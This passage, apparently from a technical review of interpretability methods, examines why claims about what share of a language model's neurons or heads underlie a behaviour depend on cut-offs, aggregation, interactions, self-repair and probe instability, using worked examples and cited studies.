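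The 2.9% came from one setting in the earlier experiment, and a different limit gives a different share. Szatkowski and colleagues, who allowed models to lose 1% of their accuracy, found that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B needed about 16% of its MLP activations, against 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model here. Part of that gap could come from differences between the tuned and untuned versions. An average loss can also hide uneven damage. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so the average might rise by 2.9% while predictions at a few difficult steps in a proof become much worse. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related objection in reply to Goodfire, that the choice of prompts matters to claims of this kind.

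None of this undermines the narrower claim by Tigges and colleagues that strong activations matter much more than weak ones. Removing more than nine tenths of the activations in the chosen experts did modest damage, so a researcher studying one prediction can reasonably start with the strongest. But the result comes from a single model, and part of the apparent structure in such models may come from the router. inneratom-ai found that neurons inside experts look unusually selective when measured only on the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

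### From one token to a capability

The percentages in this dispute, like the active shares discussed at the start, are shares per token, and the neurons counted change from one token to the next. A capability such as arithmetic involves many tokens in many prompts, so its share depends on how the researcher combines the neuron sets from different tokens.

The most inclusive choice is the union, which contains every neuron that the model needs on at least one token. If every token needs the same neurons, the union never grows. If each token needs a fresh random fraction p of the neurons, the union after T tokens is

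share in the union = 1 − (1 − p)^T

| Tokens | Same neurons each time | Random neurons each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 7.8% | 56% |
| 50 | 7.8% | 98% |

Real models are somewhere between the two columns, because related tokens share some of their neurons. The union also need not approach 100%. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of models from Meta, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. In those layers, the union stays below 30% however many prompts a researcher adds. A per-token share of 7.8% is compatible with a union of nearly any size from 7.8% upwards, so "the model uses 8% of its neurons for each token" does not imply "8% of its neurons do arithmetic".

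Two common alternatives are to keep the neurons that matter on some minimum fraction of prompts, or to rank neurons by their average score over all prompts. Averaging favours neurons that contribute a little everywhere. Suppose one neuron has an effect of 0.1 on every prompt, and another has an effect of 2 only on the 1% of prompts that involve carrying a digit. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.02, so a cut-off of 0.05 keeps only the first, although the second may decide the answer whenever a carry occurs. The union across prompts would include both. *Query Circuits* (2025) therefore distinguishes between finding the circuit for one prompt and finding the circuit for a capability.

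The union has the opposite fault, because it picks up every neuron the model relies on for those tokens, including those for grammar, punctuation and topic. Removing the neurons unrelated to the behaviour requires scoring each prompt with a contrast, such as a minimal pair, whichever method of combination is used.

### The accuracy cliff

The examples so far have used scores that rise gradually as the circuit grows, but accuracy on reasoning problems can change abruptly. When Mishra removed more and more heads following the reasoning-token ranking described earlier, accuracy stayed close to the intact model's for a while and then dropped sharply.

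| Model | Accuracy of the intact model | Heads removed when accuracy has halved |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 62.7% | 40 of 336 (11.9%) |
| Instruct, 1.5B | 70.7% | 44 of 336 (13.1%) |
| Distilled, 7B | 65.3% | 118 of 784 (15.1%) |
| Instruct, 7B | 93.3% | 118 of 784 (15.1%) |

In the two smaller models, the fall was so steep that Mishra's first, coarser series of tests had no points partway down, and Mishra had to remove one head at a time to find the slope. These figures come from 150 problems and a single sample of calibration data, so the exact positions are uncertain.

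A cliff makes comparisons at a fixed percentage unreliable. Two rankings may look equally good when a researcher removes 5% of the heads, since neither has reached its cliff, and equally bad at 25%, since accuracy is near zero under both. Between those points, one may look far better than the other. In the distilled 1.5B model, for example, removing 40 heads ranked by weight size reduced accuracy to only 1.2%. Mishra therefore compared rankings only where accuracy under the reasoning-token ranking had halved, and required at least one tested point between 25% and 50% of the intact model's accuracy.

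Whether a cut-off is fragile depends on the slope of the curve of performance against number of components. Where the curve is steep, as in Mishra's models, a small change in the number of components changes performance a lot, but changing the required performance hardly changes the number needed. Where it is nearly flat, as in Elimadi's ordinary model above 85%, the opposite is true, and requiring slightly more faithfulness can multiply the share of components needed. A researcher can't tell from a single point on the curve which case applies.

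Mishra's curves also show how much the percentage depends on the direction of the test. At the halfway point, the models still had 85% to 88% of their heads. A better ranking might allow more heads to be removed, so these figures don't establish that solving word problems takes at least 85% of them. But they are far above the 3% of heads that were enough to restore most of the preference at a single step of a logic puzzle.

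### Publishing the curve or its area

The obvious remedy is to publish performance at many circuit sizes and let readers apply their own cut-off. Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark around this idea because they did not want the cut-off to affect comparisons between methods. For each ranking, they test circuits that keep 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k, the two scores introduced earlier are

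circuit performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

circuit-model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. The first is the area under the curve, and the second is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Mueller and colleagues approximate both by drawing straight lines between the tested sizes.

They also need one measure of size for circuits made of different units. They count a whole component as all of its outgoing connections, and part of a component as the corresponding fraction of them. If a block's output has 768 coordinates and 100 outgoing connections, 96 of those coordinates count as 100 × 96/768 = 12.5 connections. This puts all the circuits on the same scale, but it assumes that every coordinate is an equal share of its block.

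For the ten components above, the performance ratio is 0.758 and the distance is 0.242. A random order would average 0.5 on both. The area doesn't depend on a cut-off, but very different networks can have the same area. For example, ten components with effects of 27, 21, 21, 20, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 also have a ratio of 0.758 and a distance of 0.242.

| Behaviour to preserve | Share needed, original ten | Share needed, new ten |
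|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 70% |

The original network is more concentrated at 60% and less concentrated at every other level.

The area also depends very little on how well small circuits perform, even though almost all the percentages that make headlines are below 1%. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object that it gives as much weight to sizes from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour, as to sizes from 1% to 2%. The benchmark's choice of sizes adds to this imbalance. Joining its ten points with straight lines gives the result at 50% a weight of 0.40 in the total and the result at 1% a weight of 0.0075.

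To give small circuits more weight, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the curve on a logarithmic scale, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the stretch from 10% to 100%. They also cap faithfulness at 1, the full model's score, so that exceeding it doesn't raise the average. They illustrate the effect with two rankings for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. Even the smallest circuits from one ranking recover part of the behaviour, while those from the other recover nothing until they include about 1% of the components, and then exceed the full model's score.

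| Summary | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ratio (higher is better) | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Circuit-model distance (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Both of the benchmark's scores prefer the late curve, although someone looking for a small responsible set would want the early one.

Overshooting can also make the benchmark's two scores disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their search method with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher performance ratio, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's score, but its average distance was 0.92, against 0.24 for their method. These scores all measure sufficiency, not necessity. In a separate set of 15 combinations, Matryoshka Attribution beat the default version of their method on faithfulness in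 eight, but removing the heads it chose did less damage in 12. This is unsurprising because Matryoshka Attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, while their method trains by patching the circuit itself.

A logarithmic average still depends on where the researcher starts the scale. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness is 0 when it includes less than 1% of the components and 1 otherwise. Averaged from 0.1% to 100%, it scores 0.67. Starting at 0.01%, a natural choice when counting neurons, lowers the score to 0.50 for the same ranking. Anyone who publishes a summary score should also publish the curve, or at least the number of components needed to reach several levels of performance.

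## Why the effects of single components do not add up

The ten-component example in the previous section assumed that the effects of ablating components one at a time add up to the whole behaviour. They often don't, and in those cases "this component accounts for 10% of the behaviour" has no definite meaning. An example with two neurons shows why.

### Two neurons

Suppose only neurons A and B affect some score, and the score is 1 when both are intact and 0 when both are ablated. The table gives three ways the neurons might work together.

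| | Either is enough | Both are needed | A adds 3, B subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with only A intact | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Score with only B intact | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Share lost by ablating A | 0% | 100% | 300% |
| Share lost by ablating B | 0% | 100% | −200% |
| Sum of the two shares | 0% | 200% | 100% |

If either of two neurons is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating them one at a time suggests that neither matters, although ablating both destroys the behaviour. If both are needed, ablating either one destroys the behaviour, so each seems to account for all of it. If one works against the other, the shares add up to 100%, but shares such as 300% and −200% are hard to understand as fractions.

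Restoring one neuron after ablating both gives the reverse: 100% for each if either is enough, and 0% for each if both are needed.

Sums above 100% also occur in real models. In a preliminary test, Mishra ablated single attention heads in the distilled 7B model, which solved 68.8% of the problems when intact. Ablating the head with the highest answer-token score lowered accuracy by 67.4 points, and ablating one of three randomly chosen early heads lowered it by 45.4. These drops are 98% and 66% of the intact accuracy, which adds up to 164% for two of the model's 784 heads. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test, because it used so few random heads and some of the damage may be to the format of the answers. But better controls would not fix the problem with adding the shares.

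Whether two neurons are interchangeable or jointly necessary can also depend on the prompt and the score. Suppose each neuron adds 2 to the logit difference, while the rest of the network contributes −1 on an easy prompt and −3 on a hard one. The model answers correctly when the total is above zero.

| | Both intact | One intact | Neither intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 3 (right) | 1 (right) | −1 (wrong) |
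| Hard prompt | 1 (right) | −1 (wrong) | −3 (wrong) |

The two neurons' effects on logit difference add up exactly on both prompts, but their effects on accuracy do not, because the model answers the easy prompt correctly with either neuron and the hard prompt only with both.

### Shapley values

The best-known way to force the shares to add up is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Applied to a network, it starts with every component ablated and restores them one by one:

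Shapley value of a component = average, over all possible orders, of (score just after restoring it − score just before)

Two neurons can be added in two orders, and a neuron's value is its average effect over both. If either neuron is enough, A raises the score by 1 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second. If both are needed, these effects are swapped, so A's value is 0.5 in both cases. When A adds 3 and B subtracts 2, the order makes no difference and the values are 3 and −2.

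The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The values of all components add up to the total effect.
- Components that are interchangeable get the same value.
- A component that never changes the score gets zero.
- If a researcher adds two scores together, such as the scores on two prompts, each component's values add too.

These conditions fix some of the problems with single ablations. In the earlier invented network, either A or B could switch on C, and D was unused. Single ablations found only C. The Shapley values are 2/3 for C, 1/6 each for A and B, and 0 for D and the other 996 neurons. They add up to 1, and the three neurons that play a causal part are the only ones with nonzero values.

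However, the Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over all the orders in which neurons can be added, so it does not separate neurons that are necessary for a behaviour from neurons that are sufficient for it. It assigns 50% to each of two neurons whether they are interchangeable or both needed. If they are interchangeable, disabling the behaviour requires removing both, but a smaller network can preserve it with either one. If both are needed, removing either one disables the behaviour, and a smaller network must keep both to preserve it.

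A second number separates the cases:

interaction = score with both − score with only A − score with only B + score with neither

The interaction between two neurons is the effect of turning both on minus the sum of the effects of turning each on alone. If the behaviour is scored 1 when present and 0 when absent, the interaction is −1 when either neuron is enough, +1 when both are needed, and 0 when the effects add. With more components, there are also interactions among groups of three or more, and no single share can summarise them.

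Shapley values still need a cut-off if the aim is to count components. If any one of 100 neurons is enough for a behaviour, each gets 1% of the credit. A researcher who counts only neurons with at least 2% would find none, although the 100 together account for all of the behaviour.

Computing the values exactly requires the score for every subset of components. Six neurons have 64 subsets, and 20 have about a million. The number of subsets of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons has about 138,000 digits. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample of random orders, but each order requires about as many runs as patching every neuron once, which took 16 days in the earlier calculation. At that rate, 100 orders would take more than four years.

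The estimates would also come mostly from badly damaged networks. A neuron is equally likely to appear anywhere in a random order, so in about 90% of orders, more than a tenth of the other neurons are still ablated when its turn comes. These states never occur in normal use, and they all have the problems with abnormal activations described earlier.

### Causes that interact

Geneticists and philosophers knew of this problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin argues that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign each one a quantity of the result. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume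 of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin considers it just as absurd to attribute so many inches of a person's height to genes and so many to environment.

Scientists often respond by using the analysis of variance, which measures how much of the *variation* in results goes with variation in each cause, rather than how much each cause contributed to a result. Lewontin objects that this measure depends on how common each condition is in the population, so it does not describe how the causes work.

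The same thing can happen with neurons. Suppose a behaviour occurs only when neurons A and B both fire, and they fire independently of each other. The two datasets below differ only in how often each neuron fires.

| Share of the variance | A fires on 50% of prompts, B on 90% | A fires on 90% of prompts, B on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 9% |
| B | 9% | 82% |
| Interaction | 9% | 9% |

The network is the same in both columns and the behaviour needs A and B equally, but the neuron that fires on 90% of prompts gets little credit because it rarely varies. As Lewontin also points out, removing a source of variation does not always reduce the total variance. In the first dataset, forcing B to fire on every prompt raises the variance of the behaviour slightly, from 0.2475 to 0.25. Mean ablation and differences in mean activation also give little credit to a neuron that hardly varies in the chosen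 dataset.

Lewontin accepts that the analysis works when effects add, but rejects the usual reasons for assuming that they do. One of these reasons is that an additive model is a good first approximation, like the first term of a Taylor series. Lewontin replies that this approximation holds only near the point around which it is made. The same objection applies to attribution patching, which keeps only that first term.

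The philosopher Northcott extends the criticism, arguing that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength, but proposes another measure to replace it. So one can reject the technique without concluding that causal strength is unmeasurable. The same seems true for networks. A researcher can define a share and calculate it, but what the number measures depends on the definition.

### Measuring every combination

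Instead of shares, Lewontin recommends studying the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. Nobody can make such a table for complex human traits, because the same person can't be raised in several environments. A researcher can easily make one for a small set of neurons, since the same network can be run as often as needed.

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of their six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts, ablating the same other neurons as in their sufficiency test. The score is the mean KL divergence, so lower is better.

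| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

Keeping all six components improves the score by 4.50. Keeping only the neuron in layer 14 improves it by 3.88, or 86% of that amount. If the other five are already kept, adding this neuron improves the score by at most 0.01, or 0.2%. Both percentages are correct for the same neuron and the same prompts. A Shapley value would average these two results with those from keeping only some of the other five.

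The table is more useful than any such average because it shows that the neuron in layer 14 is the strongest, but that the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and it does not hold for all the groups they found. In a group that copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Single ablations would have identified that neuron, so they do not always fail, but their results alone do not show when they have.

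### Self-repair

Some redundancy appears only after an ablation. Wang and colleagues, who found the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects, noticed backup heads that became more active when other heads were removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball).

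McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

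Their examples show why. After they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Several later MLP blocks normally lower the answer's score, and these lowered it less. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Contribution to the answer's score | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 3 | 0 |
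| Later attention layer | 1 | 2 |
| Later MLP blocks | −1.5 | −1 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 |

The layer contributed 3, but ablating it causes a drop of only 1.5. If the cut-off is 2, the layer counts as responsible by its direct effect but not by its total effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in several model families when single heads were ablated. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and on some prompts it more than made up for the missing head. This variation makes it difficult to correct a share by multiplying every ablation effect by a standard factor. Part of the self-repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. If ablating a head reduces that size from 5 to 4, every remaining contribution counts for 25% more, even though no remaining component has changed what it does.

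More recent work suggests that later layers offset earlier ones even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means no relation. If both layers add vectors of the same length, −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first.

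This pattern was missing early in training and developed during pretraining. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction also changed, roughly in proportion. An ablation would therefore remove both a contribution and some of the correction that normally follows, so its measured effect would be smaller than the contribution. They measured whole layers, so it is unclear how much of this applies to single neurons. The pattern also cannot fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads, is one of the two model families without it.

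Backup components make the Shapley value ambiguous in another way. Suppose head Q does nothing unless head P is ablated, and then replaces it completely. The behaviour is lost only when both heads are ablated, so P and Q get 50% each, as would two neurons when either is enough. But in every normal run, only P contributes. Q should be counted in the share if the share is meant to describe what would have to be removed to stop the behaviour, but not if it is meant to describe how the model normally produces it.

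### Single neurons and groups of 100

Mishra goes further and concludes that the importance of single neurons for reasoning cannot be measured at all. Mishra ablated groups of MLP neurons in the distilled 1.5B model and measured the change in NLL on the reasoning tokens of the model's solutions to maths problems, then compared the rankings from two separate halves of the data.

| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between the two halves |
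|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

A correlation of 0.059 means that a neuron's rank in one half barely predicts its rank in the other. A "top 0.1% of neurons" taken from such a ranking would contain mostly different neurons each time. The ranking is fairly stable for groups of 100.

Mishra also compared the effect of ablating each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of its members' separate effects. Ablating the group raised the NLL in 45 cases, as expected if the neurons help with reasoning. The sum of the separate effects was negative in all 50, which would mean that the neurons do harm, so the signs disagreed in 90% of groups. The group effect was also typically about a tenth of the size of the sum. Mishra attributes these differences to the effects of individual neurons cancelling.

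If the sum of the neurons' individual effects has the opposite sign from their joint effect, either the neurons interact or something is wrong with the measurements. Cancellation alone cannot explain the mismatch. If one neuron adds 3 and another subtracts 2, their effects partly cancel, but the sum is 1 and, without interaction, the effect of the pair is also 1.

Measurement error is a serious concern because the effects are so small. The median effect of a single neuron was 24 millionths of a unit of NLL. Mishra made changes as small as the rounding errors in the model's calculations, and estimated from them that the smallest reliably measurable effect was about 100 millionths. The model used a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Each effect is a difference from the intact model's NLL, so any rounding error in that NLL would enter every difference with the same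 sign. The sum of 100 separate effects would include the error 100 times, while the group's effect would include it once.

Suppose, for example, that ablating each neuron actually raises the NLL by 3 millionths, that these effects add exactly, and that every measurement is 27 millionths too low.

| Effect, in millionths | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | +3 | −24 |
| Sum of 100 separate effects | +300 | −2,400 |
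| All 100 ablated together | +300 | +273 |

The measured column has the same pattern as Mishra's data. Single effects are about 24 in size, the sum has the wrong sign, and the group effect is about a tenth as large as the sum. This shows that the result can occur without any interaction between neurons, though it does not prove that such an error occurred. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit numbers would be a good way to check.

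The improvement from 0.059 to 0.781 does not require interaction either. If the neurons' effects add, the groups are random and each measurement has the same amount of noise, a standard formula predicts the correlation for groups of G neurons from the correlation r for single neurons:

predicted correlation = G × r / (1 + (G − 1) × r)

With r = 0.059 and G = 100, the formula gives 0.86, a little above what Mishra found. The fit is rough, since for groups of 30 it gives 0.65, well above the observed 0.367. The value of −0.366 for groups of three suggests that the correlations are quite uncertain. But a larger group would be easier to measure in any case, just as a kitchen scale can weigh 100 grains of rice but not one. The higher correlation for groups of 100 therefore does not show that the network computes in units of that size.

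It is also unclear whether the single-neuron effects were measured by ablation or only estimated. Mishra describes the experiment as ablation, but elsewhere states that the neuron scores come from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects. These estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation effects, too low to meet Mishra's own standard for single neurons. If the sums add up gradient estimates while the group effects come from real ablations, some of the disagreement between them may be estimation error.

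But the correlation of 0.65 is also too high for single-neuron effects to be pure noise. If true ablation effects were as unstable as a correlation of 0.059 implies, no measure could correlate with them much above 0.24, the square root of 0.059. The check drew neurons from different parts of the ranking, so it probably included some with effects large enough to measure.

Mishra also found that ablating the top 1% of neurons by importance, about 2,500 of them, raised the NLL by 0.70, while ablating random groups of 1% to 10% of the neurons raised it by only 0.007 to 0.085. The 0.70 increase averages about 280 millionths per neuron, nearly three times the smallest measurable effect. The ranking therefore picks out neurons that matter, even if it cannot put the other 99% in a meaningful order.

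Averaging over whole chains of thought, like averaging over prompts, can hide a neuron that matters only occasionally. An effect of 0.5 on one token in 10,000 averages out to 0.00005, which is below the smallest measurable effect. Shilov and colleagues could find single neurons with large effects partly because they measured each neuron at the token where it acts.

Mishra's experiment is good evidence against ranking all of a model's neurons by their average effect on long reasoning text and calculating a share from that ranking. It is much weaker evidence that no single neuron is important for reasoning, because it used one small model and one kind of problem, and most of the effects were too small for the method to measure.

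### Facts spread over many neurons

When removing one neuron has little effect, researchers often conclude that the behaviour is distributed, and sometimes that studying neurons is therefore pointless. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested whether a behaviour being distributed does make studying neurons pointless. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire, then checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

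Researchers found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact, and the model recalled facts through several interpretable paths. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes this neuron fire did not mention John. The neuron looks unrelated to either fact if judged by its inputs, although its output has an obvious role in both.

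Just as either of two neurons can be enough to produce a behaviour, a network can have several paths to the same fact. If five neurons can each supply a fact, a researcher has to remove all five to make the model forget it, but needs to keep only one to preserve it. The share of neurons that must be removed to break the behaviour is then five times the share that must be kept to sustain it, even though each neuron may be easy to understand.

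Tigges and colleagues also found, in a different model, that short descriptions of neurons could predict when they would fire, so the result does not rest on one group's methods. Some of the relatedness is unsurprising, because a neuron whose removal changes the model's answer away from "John" probably promotes "John". Neurons that represent something else about the fact, such as the Bible or computer security, are better evidence that people can follow how the model recalls it. A useful control would measure how often people judge neurons chosen for one fact to be related to a different fact.

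## Testing whether another set would have done as well

If several groups of neurons can each supply the same fact, a search that returns one group has found only one of the possible answers. The share may still be a reasonable estimate of how many neurons the model needs, but which neurons are on the list depends partly on how the search happened to run. The usual check is to repeat the selection under slightly different conditions and see whether it picks the same components.

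### Repeating the selection

A researcher can change the data, the random seed, the method or the dataset. The standard way to vary the data is the bootstrap. From a collection of 1,000 prompts, the researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and about 37% not at all, and runs the whole selection again. Several rounds give several sets, and the researcher compares each pair by Jaccard overlap:

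J(A, B) = number of components in both A and B / number in A or B

Two sets of ten neurons that share six have 14 different neurons between them, so this measure puts their overlap at 6/14, or 0.43, even though each set shares 60% of its members with the other. For sets of equal size with overlap J, the fraction in common is 2J / (1 + J), so an overlap of 0.5 means that they share two thirds of their members.

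The overlap expected by chance depends on the share of components in each set. Two random sets that each contain a fraction p of the components overlap by about p / (2 − p), which is 0.0005 for a share of 0.1% and 0.33 for a share of 50%. An overlap of 0.4 is therefore far above chance for two tiny sets, but only slightly above it for two sets that each contain half the network.

No pass mark has been established. Cavus and colleagues raise a concern when the average overlap falls below 0.7. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap rounds. Both present these numbers as rules of thumb.

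A high overlap between repetitions shows that the selection is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out another set that would work as well. Suppose neurons A and B do equally well, and the method always breaks the tie in favour of A. Every repetition will return A, so to find B, the researcher has to remove A from the candidates and search again. If the second set works as well as the first, the first was not unique.

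### Why a sparse probe keeps one of several correlated neurons

The L1 probes behind the hallucination figures are especially prone to selecting neurons arbitrarily. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and a good prediction needs a total weight of 2 on the pair. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2, so the probe could end up with any of them. Real neurons are never exactly identical, but when two are very similar, a slight advantage in one sample of questions can decide which one gets all the weight. Cavus and colleagues trace this point to the statisticians Zou and Hastie, who described it in 2005.

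An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights instead. It is 4 for (2, 0) but only 2 for (1, 1), so it spreads weight evenly over correlated neurons. Suppose that ten identical neurons need a total weight of 2, and that an eleventh, unrelated neuron needs a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that both penalties cause, the weights are as follows:

| Penalty | Ten identical neurons | Eleventh neuron | Top-ranked neuron |
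|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 for one of them, 0 for the rest | 0.5 | One of the ten |
| L2 | 0.2 each | 0.5 | The eleventh |

The two probes make the same predictions but rank different neurons as most important. This suggests that the neurons are correlated, but it does not show which ranking is right.

### Hallucination neurons in one model

Gao and colleagues selected about 35 of the 348,160 MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B, or 0.10 per thousand. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, a classifier using these neurons detected hallucinations with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. Cavus and colleagues also used TriviaQA to search this model, kept nine neurons, and detected hallucinations well with them. Even if all nine were among the earlier 35, the overlap between the two sets would be only about 9/35, or 0.26.

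Part of the gap comes from the strength of the penalty. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed value. Gao and colleagues tried several and kept the one that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The TriviaQA score favours neurons that the model can lose without answering fewer trivia questions correctly. That is sensible for someone who wants to suppress the neurons safely, but it makes the set a poor place to look for neurons necessary for answering.

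Cavus and colleagues then tested how strongly the data determined which neurons they selected, using TriviaQA, BioASQ (a biomedical dataset) and NQ-Open (general questions from the web). The TriviaQA row comes from a repeat run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Average overlap of bootstrap sets | Also top-ranked under L2 |
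|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the probe left out. This makes it likely, but does not prove, that substitutes exist. At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron accounts for only about half of the other's variance. Some of the correlation may also come from scoring each neuron relative to its layer, because all the scores in a layer rise together when the layer's output shrinks.

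The bootstrap overlaps of 0.45 to 0.69 mean that two sets typically share around 60% to 80% of their neurons. Sets of four to ten neurons drawn at random from 348,160 would almost never overlap, so this is strong evidence that the probe responds to something real. But each run gives a partly different answer about which neurons are involved.

A comparison between datasets comes closest to testing a replacement set. The BioASQ and NQ-Open selections have no neuron in common. When Cavus and colleagues applied the NQ-Open classifier to BioASQ, it scored a hallucinated answer above a faithful one 81% of the time. The classifier trained on BioASQ did so 97% of the time. A handful of different neurons therefore carried much of the same information, though not all of it. But the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets share four neurons, and one of these, in layer 16, also turned up in MedGemma 4B, a medical version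 of the model.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search in five models from other developers. When they changed only the random seed, the selected sets overlapped by 0.467 on average (range 0.351 to 0.640). They take this as evidence of a real signal, which is fair when the overlap expected by chance is near zero. But this kind of L1 probe normally has a single best solution, so a new seed should not change the selected set. Either the seed also changed how they split the data, or the fitting stopped before it reached the solution. Either way, more than a third of a typical set changed from one seed to the next.

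Vaddi and Vaddi also trained a classifier in each of six domains and applied it to the other five. On average, a classifier had a 78.3% chance of scoring a hallucinated answer above a faithful one in its own domain, and a 56.3% chance in the others. They describe this as a loss of about 28%, but guessing already gives 50%, so the margin over guessing fell by 78%, from 28.3 percentage points to 6.3. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains.

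That conclusion seems too strong, because the domains also differ in their tasks. The financial questions ask for the sentiment of a sentence, and the code questions ask whether a program is vulnerable. Few people would call a wrong answer to either a hallucination. Transfer was best between law and science, which are both multiple-choice tests, so the shared format could explain it just as well as shared reasoning. Cavus and colleagues used only open questions about facts, and their classifiers beat guessing in all six transfers between datasets, with scores from 63% to 87%. The neurons seem to generalise better across topics than across types of task.

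### The effect of suppressing them

A set of neurons can have a special causal role even if other sets predict the behaviour equally well. Cavus and colleagues tested for such a role by setting the selected neurons to zero, doubling them, and intervening on random neurons from the same layers. They used 500 questions and five random seeds.

| Accuracy of the model | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
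|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

In Gemma, suppressing the nine neurons lowered the score by 2.4 points, and suppressing randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, more than half as much. The difference is one point, or five questions in 500. Cavus and colleagues say that the effect goes beyond the random baseline, but the significance test they report compares suppression with the unchanged model. Testing the one-point difference would require suppressing many random sets to see how much their effects vary.

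The MedGemma results suggest that the effects of random sets vary a lot. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points with the random neurons, twice the size of the 0.9-point drop with the seven selected neurons. If an arbitrary set can shift the score that far, the drop does not show that the selected neurons are special, even though it is statistically significant against the unchanged model (p = 0.026).

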